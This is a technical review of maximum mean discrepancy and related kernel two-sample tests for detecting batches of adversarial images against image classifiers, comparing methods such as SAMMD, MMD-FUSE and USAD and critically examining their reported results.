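A test with a characteristic kernel is consistent, meaning that its power against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the samples grow. Consistency doesn't guarantee any particular power at a given sample size, and Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can do so without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose Q picks at random from a fixed collection of 250,000 images drawn from P. If P is continuous, the total variation between P and Q is 1. But 500 picks from Q contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and they are then 500 independent draws from P. (The paper gives 63% as a lower bound, but the probability falls towards exp(−½), about 61%, as the sample grows and the collection size stays at its square.) Enlarging the collection makes repeats arbitrarily rare.

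For a particular pair of distributions, Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, derive an approximate formula for the power. With m inputs in each sample,

power ≈ Φ( MMD²/s − c/(ms) ),

where s is the standard deviation of the estimate when P and Q differ, c/m is the threshold that the estimate has to exceed, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since s shrinks like 1/√m, the first term grows like √m and the second shrinks like 1/√m. For large samples, the best kernel is therefore the one with the highest ratio of squared MMD to its standard deviation. When the difference is small relative to the sample size, the threshold matters as well.

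MMD alone is a poor predictor of a test's power. Multiplying the kernel by 10 multiplies squared MMD, s and c by 10, so the test makes the same decisions. An early method chose the kernel with the largest MMD, but Sutherland and colleagues point out that this ignores the variance.

The usual way to set the bandwidth b is the median heuristic, which uses the median distance between all pairs of inputs. According to Sutherland and colleagues, it often works well but fails when P and Q differ at a different scale from the overall variation in the data. This is the case for adversarial images, because an attack changes an image by much less than the typical difference between two natural images.

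The isotropic Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The typical distance between two natural inputs is 19.6, which is also the median-heuristic bandwidth, and a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has length 1.74. If the attack adds the same shift to every input, MMD is only 0.07, but a permutation test with 20 inputs in each sample detects the shift almost every time. If the attack chooses the sign of each change at random, the same test needs about 2,700 inputs in each sample to detect the attack even half the time, at α = 0.05. With a kernel this wide, the test mostly compares the means of the two samples, which random signs leave unchanged.

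Reducing the bandwidth to a quarter of its size lowers the 2,700 to about 180. A test of whether the average squared pixel value has risen needs only about 14, because it measures the property that the random signs change. Widening the kernel doesn't help. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a 2015 finding that the power of the Gaussian-kernel test no longer depends on the bandwidth once the bandwidth exceeds the median distance.

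The method of setting the threshold also affects power. Gretton and colleagues derive a threshold that is valid for any distribution and needs no shuffling. With 500 inputs in each sample, kernel values of at most 1 and α = 0.05, the threshold for the biased estimate of MMD is 0.22. The fixed shift that a permutation test detects with 20 inputs would give an estimate far below this.

Dimension matters too, because MMD can shrink as dimension grows while the error of its estimate stays the same. Reddi and colleagues argue that many people looked only at the error and so believed that the test works well in high dimensions. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates and means a distance ‖δ‖ apart, they derive

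MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (b²(1 + 2σ²/b²)^(d/2 + 1)).

The paper defines its kernel without the 2 in the denominator, but the formula matches the version used here. Suppose the means differ by σ in only one coordinate. The KL divergence is then ½ however many dimensions there are, so by that measure the problem gets no harder as dimension grows. With b = σ√d, which grows at the same rate as the median heuristic, squared MMD falls from 0.033 in 10 dimensions to 0.00037 in 1,000. If the bandwidth grows more slowly, squared MMD falls exponentially. In the paper's simulations, the test's power fell with dimension at every bandwidth tried.

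Earlier experiments had found little loss of power because they shifted the mean in every coordinate, which makes the KL divergence grow with dimension. A max-norm attack that changes every pixel can resemble those easier experiments, while an attack that changes only a few pixels is closer to the hard case.

*On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) studies a faster version of the test, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of samples. If the size of the mean shift relative to the noise stays fixed, the power of this version approaches 1 even as the dimension grows, as long as the number of samples grows faster. However, Sutherland and colleagues note that it often needs m² samples to match the power of the full test with m.

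### The first tests on adversarial data

Grosse and colleagues ran the Gaussian-kernel test on three datasets. MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. DREBIN describes Android apps, some of them malware, by yes-or-no features, which the researchers reduced from 545,333 to 955. MicroRNA contains medical measurements from 3,966 blood samples, and the researchers used five of its features.

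They attacked neural networks with FGSM and with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential features one at a time. They attacked support vector machines by moving inputs across the decision boundary, and decision trees by changing the features that led to the current prediction. On MNIST, JSMA changed about 20 pixels per image and the decision-tree attack changed about one.

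Besides MMD they measured the energy distance,

2 × average of ‖x − y‖ − average of ‖x − x′‖ − average of ‖y − y′‖.

This is the formula for squared MMD with −‖x − y‖ in place of the kernel, so there is no bandwidth to choose. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the unbiased estimate is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2.

The table shows their results on MNIST, averaged over sets of 1,000 images. Mirroring, subsampling and blurring are not attacks.

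| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| JSMA | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| Support-vector-machine attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.5 |

The numbers are only useful relative to the first row. Squared MMD can't exceed 2 with a kernel between 0 and 1, and energy distance should be close to zero for two natural samples, so both columns must use some other scale. Both measures rise with the strength of FGSM and barely register the one-pixel attack. MMD also rises more for mirrored digits than for weak FGSM, so a high value doesn't identify an attack. (The paper's text says that blur significantly increases only the energy distance, but its table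 has MMD rising and energy distance falling slightly.)

Grosse and colleagues set α = 0.05 and looked for the smallest sample size at which all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the null hypothesis. On natural data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as expected at this significance level.

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
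| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | more than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

Some of these successes were easy. FGSM and the attack on support vector machines turn DREBIN's yes-or-no features into fractions, which the paper acknowledges are simple to spot. On MNIST, FGSM used a perturbation budget of 0.275, almost nine times the 8/255 common for colour photographs.

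Testing each class separately reduced some of the sample sizes the test needed, for example from 50 to 10 for FGSM on DREBIN. One can group the attacked inputs by their original class or by the class the model predicts, but a defender usually knows only the prediction. According to the paper's text, grouping by predicted class is more effective, and grouping by original class fails for decision trees on MNIST. The paper's table shows the opposite for that case, where 50 inputs were enough when grouped by original class but 500 were too few when grouped by predicted class.

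Detection also got worse when the batch included natural inputs. If a fraction λ of the batch is adversarial, the difference between the mean embeddings is multiplied by λ and the squared MMD by λ². A batch with 10% adversarial inputs therefore has 1% of the squared MMD of a fully adversarial batch.

Since the test can't identify individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues also added an outlier class to the classifier's outputs. They generated adversarial inputs against an ordinary model, then trained a new model on batches of two-thirds natural inputs and one-third adversarial inputs, with the adversarial inputs labelled as outliers. They then attacked the new model.

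On MNIST, the new model put at least 99.7% of FGSM inputs with budgets of 0.2 or more in the outlier class, and about 84% of JSMA inputs. Accuracy on natural digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the model flagged about 0.5% of them as outliers. On DREBIN, the extra class gave no protection against FGSM. JSMA still succeeded but had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

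The outlier class didn't always generalize to new attacks. A model trained on JSMA inputs detected 96.6% of FGSM inputs with a budget of 0.275, but a model trained on FGSM inputs detected only 9.6% of JSMA inputs. The defender therefore has to train on the right attack, whereas the MMD test needs no adversarial examples.

### Failure on colour photographs

Other researchers soon reported that the Gaussian-kernel test failed to distinguish adversarial photographs from natural ones. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They used six attacks, including FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, at eight perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, and kept only images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The test failed to detect the attacks even with 500 images in each set and α = 0.05.

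This is consistent with the MNIST results, because the attacks on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. An FGSM perturbation of 0.275 on a 784-pixel digit has a Euclidean length of up to 7.7, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. Digits also have a plain background, and Grosse and colleagues note that the pixels at the borders are barely used, so changes there stand out. In photographs, almost every pixel varies from image to image.

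Gao and colleagues attribute the test's missed attacks to an untuned bandwidth and to the Gaussian kernel itself, which treats all parts of the input space alike instead of concentrating on where the distributions differ. They also suspect that adversarial images in a batch depend on one another, but this mainly threatens the test's control of Type I error and doesn't explain the missed attacks.

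The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so MMD was positive for any attack that changed the distribution of images. With 500 images, however, the test couldn't distinguish that value from sampling noise. Gao and colleagues detected the attacks far more often after tuning the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth for test power, and more often still with a kernel that compares semantic features.

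## Maximum mean discrepancy computed on a classifier's features

Gao and colleagues use the kernel on semantic features in a test they call semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), which also replaces shuffling with a method designed for inputs that depend on one another. The new kernel and its tuning explain the gain in power over the plain Gaussian kernel, but the case for replacing shuffling is weaker.

### A kernel on features and pixels

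Let g(x) be the semantic features of an image x. The kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − η) κ(g(x), g(y)) + η] q(x, y),

where κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels and η is a small constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves an image by 1.74 in pixel space, where q has a bandwidth of 19.6, and by three bandwidths in feature space. The pixel kernel q is then 0.996, which on its own indicates that the natural image and its adversarial version are almost identical. The feature kernel κ is 0.011, so with η = 0.01 the combined kernel is 0.021, which indicates that the two images are nearly unrelated.

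A kernel on features alone would have a blind spot. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, point out that it is characteristic only if no two images share the same features, and a classifier learns to discard detail. The constant η removes the blind spot. Squared MMD is linear in the kernel, so multiplying out the formula gives

MMD²(k) = (1 − η) MMD²(κq) + η MMD²(q).

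Neither term can be negative, and the last one is positive whenever P and Q differ, because q is characteristic. (If q is Gaussian, the first term is positive too, so the constant is mainly a safeguard.) But this guarantee has little practical value, because the last term is a small fraction of the pixel-based MMD, which the earlier tests could not distinguish from noise. The test's power therefore has to come from the features.

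Gao and colleagues measured the MMD between natural and adversarial data at five layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to choose which layer's features to use. The MMD was larger at the last convolutional block than at the earlier ones. They used the next layer, which averages that block's outputs and so has fewer dimensions.

Liu and colleagues had introduced the same kernel formula, but their g was a network trained from scratch to distinguish the two samples. Such a kernel can have hundreds of thousands of parameters. SAMMD keeps the classifier fixed and learns only η and the two bandwidths.

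### Tuning the kernel for power

SAMMD looks for the kernel with the highest ratio of squared MMD to its standard deviation, the criterion of Sutherland and colleagues. With n images in each sample, it estimates this ratio from the quantities

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ).

The average of Hᵢⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j estimates squared MMD. To estimate the variance, one averages Hᵢⱼ over j for each i and takes four times the variance of these n averages. The test adds 10⁻⁸ to keep the denominator from reaching zero.

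The defender can't use the same images to tune the kernel and run the test. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains that a test whose kernel was chosen for its high ratio on the test data would reject the null hypothesis far too often, because the kernel would fit chance differences between the samples. Shuffling could correct for this only if the defender retrained the kernel after every shuffle. SAMMD therefore tunes the kernel on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest.

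Liu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the estimated ratio converges to the true one for all kernels in a family at once, so with enough data the tuning finds the best one. Their error bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is smaller for SAMMD, which has three, than for a deep kernel, which has hundreds of thousands. They also show that when N inputs are split between training and testing, the number of training inputs that maximizes their bound on power grows like (N√log N)^(3/4), so the share used for training should shrink as N grows.

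If adversarial inputs depend on one another, the true standard deviation changes by a factor that can differ between kernels. Gao and colleagues leave this factor out because it is bounded, but it can still change which kernel ranks first.

### The wild bootstrap

A permutation test assumes independent inputs. Suppose a query batch of 500 consists of four near-identical copies of each of 125 images, while the reference set has 500 independent images from the same distribution. The batch's mean embedding varies as much as that of 125 independent images. Shuffling scatters the copies over both sets, so their contributions to the difference between the mean embeddings partly cancel. On average, the squared distance between the mean embeddings is 2.5 times as large for the actual split as for a shuffled one, so the test flags such batches too often.

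*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) solves this problem for time series such as audio. Instead of shuffling the inputs, the method multiplies each input's contribution to the mean embedding by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, then recomputes the statistic. Subtracting the average multiplier from each multiplier first has the same effect as subtracting the sample's mean embedding from each contribution, so it removes any real difference between the samples. The remaining random variation sets the threshold.

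The multipliers are themselves a time series:

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) zₜ,

where the zₜ are independent standard normal numbers. Two multipliers r places apart have correlation e^(−r/l). Neighbouring inputs that vary together thus get similar multipliers, and their contributions add up as they do in the real data. The theory requires l to grow with the sample size, but more slowly.

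Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l between 0.1 and 20 and chose 0.2 because it brought the Type I error on natural images closest to 5%. At l = 0.2, neighbouring multipliers have a correlation of 0.007. If the four copies in the example are next to each other, l = 20 reproduces about 94% of the variance of their sum, but l = 0.2 reproduces about 25%, no more than independent multipliers would. Choosing l this way gave no reason to prefer a larger value, because the natural images were independent. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022), a study of attacks on the tests, uses l = 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.14.

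When both samples came from a dependent adversarial set, Gao and colleagues found that a tuned Gaussian-kernel test had a Type I error above 5%, and that the wild bootstrap returned it to the expected level. If they used l = 0.2 in that experiment too, the correlation between multipliers can't explain the improvement.

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags natural data, so the main concern is dependence among natural inputs, such as consecutive video frames, rather than among adversarial images.

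### How strong is the evidence for dependence?

Gao and colleagues built two sets of adversarial images that they expected to be dependent. They made the first by using FGSM to attack a classifier on its own training images. For the second, they ran Square, a black-box attack, four times on each test image and mixed the results.

They measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. With suitable kernels it is zero only under independence. The researchers drew two disjoint subsets of 500 images, computed HSIC between them and averaged over 100 repetitions. The table gives some of their values in units of 10⁻⁵. (The paper prints the unit as "10e-5", which strictly means 10⁻⁴.)

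| Perturbation budget | Attacked training images | Four attacks per test image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (natural data) | 2.1948 | 2.1948 |
| 8/255 | 2.2409 | 2.2346 |
| 16/255 | 2.3727 | 2.3835 |
| 20/255 | 2.4805 | 2.4998 |

The score rises by 13–14% at the largest budget but only about 2% at 8/255. Independent images could also produce this rise, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence of dependence. The formula in their appendix includes each image's similarity to itself, which makes the score positive even when the images are independent. For n independent pairs, the expected score is about V²/n, where V is one minus the average similarity between two different images. Any perturbation that adds to the spread of pixel values raises V by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the budget. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 should therefore multiply the rise by about 4,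 which is close to the factors of 3.9 and 4.7 for the two sets in the table.

The random pairing also means that the four copies have almost no effect on the score. HSIC matches the first image of one subset with the first of the other, and so on. In a pool of almost 40,000 images, fewer than one repetition in 20 would match even a single pair of copies. The copies are dependent by construction, but these numbers don't show it. A control set of independent adversarial images would have helped separate dependence from the effect of the perturbation's size.

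### The test step by step

1. Split the natural images and the query batch into a training part and a test part each.
2. Run all the images through the classifier and keep their semantic features.
3. Draw small batches from both training parts, estimate the ratio of squared MMD to its standard deviation, and adjust η and the bandwidths by gradient ascent to increase it. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
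4. Fix the kernel and compute squared MMD on the test parts.
5. Generate one series of multipliers for the natural images and one for the queries, subtract each series' average, and recompute the statistic with every k(x, y) multiplied by the multipliers of x and y. Repeat many times.
6. Take as the p-value the share of recomputed values that are at least as large as the original, and flag the batch if this is below α.

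Step 5 follows the version in the paper's appendix, for which Gao and colleagues prove that the threshold becomes correct as the samples grow. Their pseudocode combines the multipliers differently. The p-value in step 6 can be zero because it omits the 1 that Phipson and Smyth recommend adding to both the numerator and the denominator.

### Detection results

Gao and colleagues tuned the tests on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, evaluated them on 100 random subsets of the remaining images, and repeated this 20 times. They attacked ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of house-number photographs), and a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet.

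Two of the baselines are classifier two-sample tests, which train a new classifier on the training split to distinguish reference from query images, then apply it to the test split. One checks whether the classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%, and the other compares its average score on the two samples. Liu and colleagues show that both are MMD tests with special kernels. With the accuracy kernel, MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and 50%. A classifier test has to learn its whole decision rule from the training split, whereas a deep kernel learns only a way to represent the images, and the test split then determines where the distributions differ.

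In their experiments, this difference affected the tests' power. With 400 real and 400 generated MNIST digits, the deep-kernel test had a power of 0.996, compared with 0.706 and 0.646 for the classifier tests and 0.363 for a tuned Gaussian kernel. Training the same deep kernel to maximize power rather than to minimize classification loss raised its average power over four datasets from 0.597 to 0.761.

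The table lists the tests that Gao and colleagues compared. The Type I errors are for SVHN with α = 0.05, and the runtimes are for tuning a test and applying it to 100 subsets of CIFAR-10.

| Test | Learned from the training split | Type I error | Runtime in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMMD | Three kernel parameters | 5.3% | 12.5 |
| Deep kernel | A network and kernel parameters | 3.7% | 47.3 |
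| Classifier test, average score | A classifier | 3.6% | 48.8 |
| Classifier test, accuracy | A classifier | 4.3% | 160.8 |
| Gaussian kernel, tuned | One bandwidth | 1.7% | 11.1 |
| Mean embeddings at chosen points | The points | 2.2% | 56.3 |
| Smoothed characteristic functions | The frequencies | 2.2% | 3.6 |
| Gaussian kernel, untuned | Nothing | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Several baselines rejected natural data much less often than the allowed 5%, which may have reduced their power somewhat. Two others, based on Mahalanobis distances and local dimensionality, rejected natural data far too often to be valid tests.

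With 500 images per set and a budget of 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power against all six attacks on CIFAR-10. It also ranked first at every budget from 6/255 to 20/255, on both supposedly dependent sets, and on SVHN, where detection was easier for every test. SAMMD still did better when the researchers also used the wild bootstrap with the tuned Gaussian kernel and the deep kernel, so its advantage comes from the semantic features. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth did worse on the same features, so tuning matters too.

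SAMMD kept its lead as the sets got smaller and when natural images made up part of the query batch. Its power still drops in small batches. Zhou and colleagues measured a power of 91% for MMD on semantic features with 100 adversarial images, but 59% with 20. The experiments of Gao and colleagues may overstate the test's power on small sets, because they describe only a training split of 500 images per side. If they kept that split for every set size, a test on 10 images used a kernel tuned on 500 others from the same attack.

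A defender can use features from a different network than the one under attack. SAMMD detected attacks on ResNet-18 with features from ResNet-34, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial images made for one network to fool others. But the two networks have closely related designs and the same training data, so the result is weak evidence about very different architectures.

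The paper also tests SAMMD against attackers who know about its kernel. All of the ordinary adversarial images fooled the classifier, compared with 89.08% and 61.34% in two adaptive settings, and SAMMD still detected the adaptive attacks. According to the paper, an attacker can't target the exact kernel because the defender tunes it on the incoming data after the attack. The attackers in these tests therefore targeted a kernel with fixed parameters, and a stronger attacker might try to anticipate the tuning.

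### Combining many kernels

Splitting the data can greatly reduce the test's power when the query batch is small. If the two terms in Sutherland and colleagues' formula for power are 4 and 2, power is Φ(4 − 2), or about 98%. Setting aside half of the sample for training changes both terms to 2.83, and power falls to 50%. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* describes this loss and proposes a correction that allows tuning and testing on the same data. If the training half has too few inputs, the estimated ratio is also unreliable and the kernel overfits.

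Later tests avoid splitting the data by using many kernels at once, typically Gaussian kernels with a range of bandwidths. Every query then contributes to the test, and the defender doesn't need to know the scale at which the attack shows up.

MMDAgg runs one MMD test per kernel and rejects the null hypothesis if any test statistic exceeds its threshold. Without adjusted thresholds, ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. MMDAgg uses resampling to estimate how often at least one test would reject by chance, and sets the thresholds as low as possible while keeping that rate within the chosen level. Dividing the level by ten would also control false alarms, but the thresholds would be higher than necessary because tests with similar bandwidths tend to agree. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) runs MMDAgg with two separate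 sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 steps of bisection, which takes more computation than one permutation test.

MMD-FUSE combines the kernels into a single statistic and needs only one permutation test. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, take a soft maximum of the squared MMD estimates, each divided by a measure of the kernel's size:

FUSE = (1/λ) log( average over kernels of exp(λ · normalised MMD²) ).

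The soft maximum is close to the average for small λ and close to the maximum for large λ. If nine kernels give 0 and one gives 3, the average is 0.3, and the soft maximum is 1.86 for λ = 2 and 2.77 for λ = 10. A kernel that detects the attack can therefore dominate the statistic even if most kernels do not detect it.

*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains the drawbacks of a plain maximum. It increases as kernels are added, even useless ones, and the scale of MMD varies with the bandwidth. A permutation test would still control the Type I error, because the maximum also increases on the shuffled data, but the higher threshold would reduce power. MMD-FUSE can also adapt its kernels to the data, as long as it ignores which inputs are queries. For example, it can learn features from the pooled sample with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and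 reconstruct its inputs. The test stays valid because shuffling doesn't change the pooled sample.

Neither method corrects for two kernels that carry the same information. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) corrects for this by putting the MMD estimates into a vector v and using the statistic vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of these estimates under the null hypothesis. If two standardised estimates both equal 2, the statistic is 8 when they are uncorrelated but 4.2 when their correlation is 0.9, barely more than the 4 that one kernel would give. In the paper's simulations, the combined test beat single-kernel tests whose bandwidth had been optimised with twice as much data.

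MMD-DUAL also accounts for the correlation between kernels, but it learns the kernels, so it again needs training data. It favours kernels that differ from one another, because tuning each for power alone tends to produce nearly identical kernels.

Combining kernels helps only if at least one of them is sensitive to the attack. For images, a kernel on raw pixels may not be sensitive enough at any bandwidth, so a defender would probably still want to apply these tests to semantic features.

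### What the test costs in use

Because SAMMD reads a classifier's internal activations, a defender who only calls another company's model would have to train a substitute.

Tuning also uses up queries. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the defender needs 1,000 queries from the same source before getting a result. An attacker who sends only a few images will have finished by then.

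Zhou and colleagues suggest batching a stream of traffic by keeping a queue of recent queries and testing either each full window or a sliding window. At α = 0.05, though, 1,000 windows of natural traffic would produce about 50 false alarms, and these would cluster if the windows overlapped.

A more sensitive test also detects harmless changes. Liu and colleagues used their deep kernel to compare the CIFAR-10 test set with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect new images from the same distribution. With about 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, the test rejected the null hypothesis 74% of the time, although neither set contained adversarial images.

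These limitations matter less when someone checks a dataset before using it. Gao and colleagues describe a company that buys labelled images from several annotators, some of whom may be working for a competitor and adding adversarial images. The company can wait for a large batch from each annotator, and it doesn't have to find the altered images because it can reject everything from an annotator whose batch fails the test.

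## Differences in spread and in stability under noise

Even on semantic features, an MMD test misses many attacks when the query batch is small. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the statistic. MMD compares mean embeddings, but they argue that adversarial data often differ from natural data more in how widely their features spread and how much those features change under random noise. Their test, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), measures both. It detects some attacks with only 10 queries, but an attacker who targets it can greatly reduce its power.

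### Variance discrepancy

Let g(x) be the semantic features of an input x and let ℓ be a Gaussian kernel on those features. The spread of a distribution P is

V_P = average of ℓ(g(x), g(x)) − average of ℓ(g(x), g(x′)),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P. With a Gaussian kernel the first average is 1, so the spread is one minus the average similarity between two inputs. The variance discrepancy (VD) is

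VD(P, Q) = (V_P − V_Q)².

The defender estimates VD by comparing reference inputs with one another and queries with one another, but never a reference input with a query. Moving all the features by the same amount does not change the distances within a set, so VD is zero for a pure translation. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} from the earlier MMD calculation, the average similarity within each set is 0.607, so the estimate of VD is 0, while the estimate of squared MMD is 0.769.

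Suppose P puts half its mass at −1 and half at 1, and Q does the same at −2 and 2. With the linear kernel xy, MMD is zero because both means are 0. The spreads are then the ordinary variances, 1 and 4, so VD is 9. But with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD is 0.450 and VD is only 0.005, so MMD with this kernel detects the difference in spread.

VD can't reveal a difference that MMD with the same Gaussian kernel lacks. The average similarity within P is the squared length of its mean embedding, so V_P = 1 − ‖μ_P‖², a relation that Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, also use. It follows that

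VD = (‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ_Q‖²)² ≤ 4 MMD².

If MMD is zero, the two embeddings are identical and VD is zero too. The USAD paper describes attacks that change the spread "without necessarily shifting the mean embedding", which is impossible with this kernel. The claim makes sense only if it is about statistical power with few samples.

### Why variance discrepancy can need fewer samples

The difference between the squared lengths of the mean embeddings μ_P and μ_Q equals the inner product of μ_P − μ_Q with μ_P + μ_Q. VD therefore measures the difference between the mean embeddings only along the direction of μ_P + μ_Q, while MMD adds up the differences in all directions. If the attack's effect lies mostly along μ_P + μ_Q, the other directions contribute little to MMD except sampling noise.

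The isotropic Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how large the advantage can be. When the signs of the changes are random, the MMD test described earlier needs about 2,700 inputs in each sample to detect the attack half the time, while a VD test with the same kernel needs a little over 20. In units of 10⁻⁶, the true values are of similar size, 23 for VD and 9 for squared MMD. But with 20 inputs in each sample, chance alone typically produces values of about 6 for VD and 770 for squared MMD.

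If the attack instead adds the same shift to every input, VD stays at zero no matter how many inputs there are, whereas MMD can detect the shift with 20.

Spread also affects how well MMD works. Zhou, Peng and colleagues built pairs of 30-dimensional Gaussian mixtures that all had a squared MMD of 0.005. With 50 samples, the p-values were smaller for pairs of more tightly clustered distributions, which have longer mean embeddings.

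For real images, the USAD paper plots batches by spread and MMD. Natural and adversarial batches separate clearly by spread, while their MMD values overlap considerably. The paper also compares VD with the maximum variance discrepancy from *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (Makigusa, 2020), which compares the full covariance of the kernel features instead of a single number. VD had higher power against all four attacks, with the largest gap on FGSM (0.957 versus 0.522), and took just over half the time. The full covariance contains more information, but a batch of 50 images is too small to estimate it well.

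### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

To measure stability, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input K times and computes the features of each noisy copy. The covariance matrix of these features is

Σ_x = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (g(x + δₖ) − ḡ)(g(x + δₖ) − ḡ)ᵀ,

where δₖ is the k-th noise vector and ḡ is the average of the K feature vectors. Each input thus gets its own matrix. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is the squared MMD between the matrices of natural inputs and those of queries, with a kernel ρ that scores the similarity of two matrices:

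PCD(P, Q) = average of ρ(Σ_x, Σ_x′) + average of ρ(Σ_y, Σ_y′) − 2 × average of ρ(Σ_x, Σ_y).

Zhou and colleagues first reduce the dimension of the features, and they set σ to 1/255 and K to 200. With noise this small, the features respond almost linearly, so Σ_x mainly depends on how fast they change around x. If a feature changes three times as fast around adversarial inputs, its variance under noise is nine times as large. If the features were a linear function of the input, every input would have the same covariance matrix apart from sampling error, and PCD would be zero whatever the attack.

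The argument for PCD is that adversarial inputs tend to lie near a decision boundary, where a small change has more effect. In a synthetic test with a two-dimensional classifier, Zhou and colleagues kept the spread of the queries fixed and moved them towards the boundary. As the distance fell from 0.5 to 0.02, PCD rose from 0 to 1.64, while VD stayed near zero. Increasing the spread at a fixed distance raised VD instead of PCD.

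In a real network, the last layer sets the decision boundary after earlier layers compute the features, so an input near the boundary doesn't necessarily have less stable features. Among four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, FGSM produced the images closest to the boundary. PCD detected FGSM better than the other three attacks, but with a power of only 0.311, compared with 0.222 for AutoAttack.

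### Combining the two statistics

USAD puts the two estimates into a vector T = (VD, PCD) and computes

USAD = Tᵀ S⁻¹ T,

where S is the covariance matrix of the two estimates on natural data. The weighting, which discounts what the two estimates have in common, comes from *DUAL* (2025), the paper behind MMD-DUAL. The test has four steps:

1. Repeatedly draw two disjoint sets of natural images, with the sizes of the reference set and the query batch. Compute VD and PCD for each pair of sets, and use the results to estimate S.
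2. Compute the USAD statistic for the actual reference set and query batch.
3. Shuffle the pooled images and recompute the statistic with the same S. The experiments use 100 shuffles.
4. Flag the batch if its statistic exceeds the permutation threshold.

The proof that this controls the Type I error requires the images used to estimate S to be separate from those tested, so the defender needs extra natural images. But there is no kernel to train on the queries, so the test can use all of them.

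Adding a statistic that carries little signal raises the threshold. If the estimates were normally distributed, the threshold at α = 0.05 would be 3.84 for one estimate, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three. When Zhou and colleagues added MMD as a third component, power with 50 queries from a PGD attack fell from 0.769 to 0.611 at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255. From 3/255 upwards, the test detected every batch with or without MMD.

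### Results in small batches

The main comparison uses PGD with a budget of 4/255 against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every query is adversarial and α is 0.05. The table gives test power.

| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
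| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

VD alone accounts for the result with 10 queries. The three kernel-combining tests may perform better than the table shows, because the researchers limited each to two kernels to match the two statistics in USAD. The paper's tables also give different scores for what appears to be the same setting. With 50 queries, for example, SAMMD has a power of 0.832 against this attack in one table and 0.562 in another.

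The experiments also use only images that fool the classifier, which may make detection easier at very small budgets. At 1/255, a weak attack succeeds mostly on images already close to a decision boundary, and even the unaltered originals of those images would be an unusual sample. This could explain why VD detects the single-step FGSM (0.794) far better than the stronger AutoAttack (0.261) at 1/255. At 3/255 the order is reversed, with 0.851 for FGSM and 1.000 for AutoAttack. A control batch of the originals would show how much of the test's power comes from this selection.

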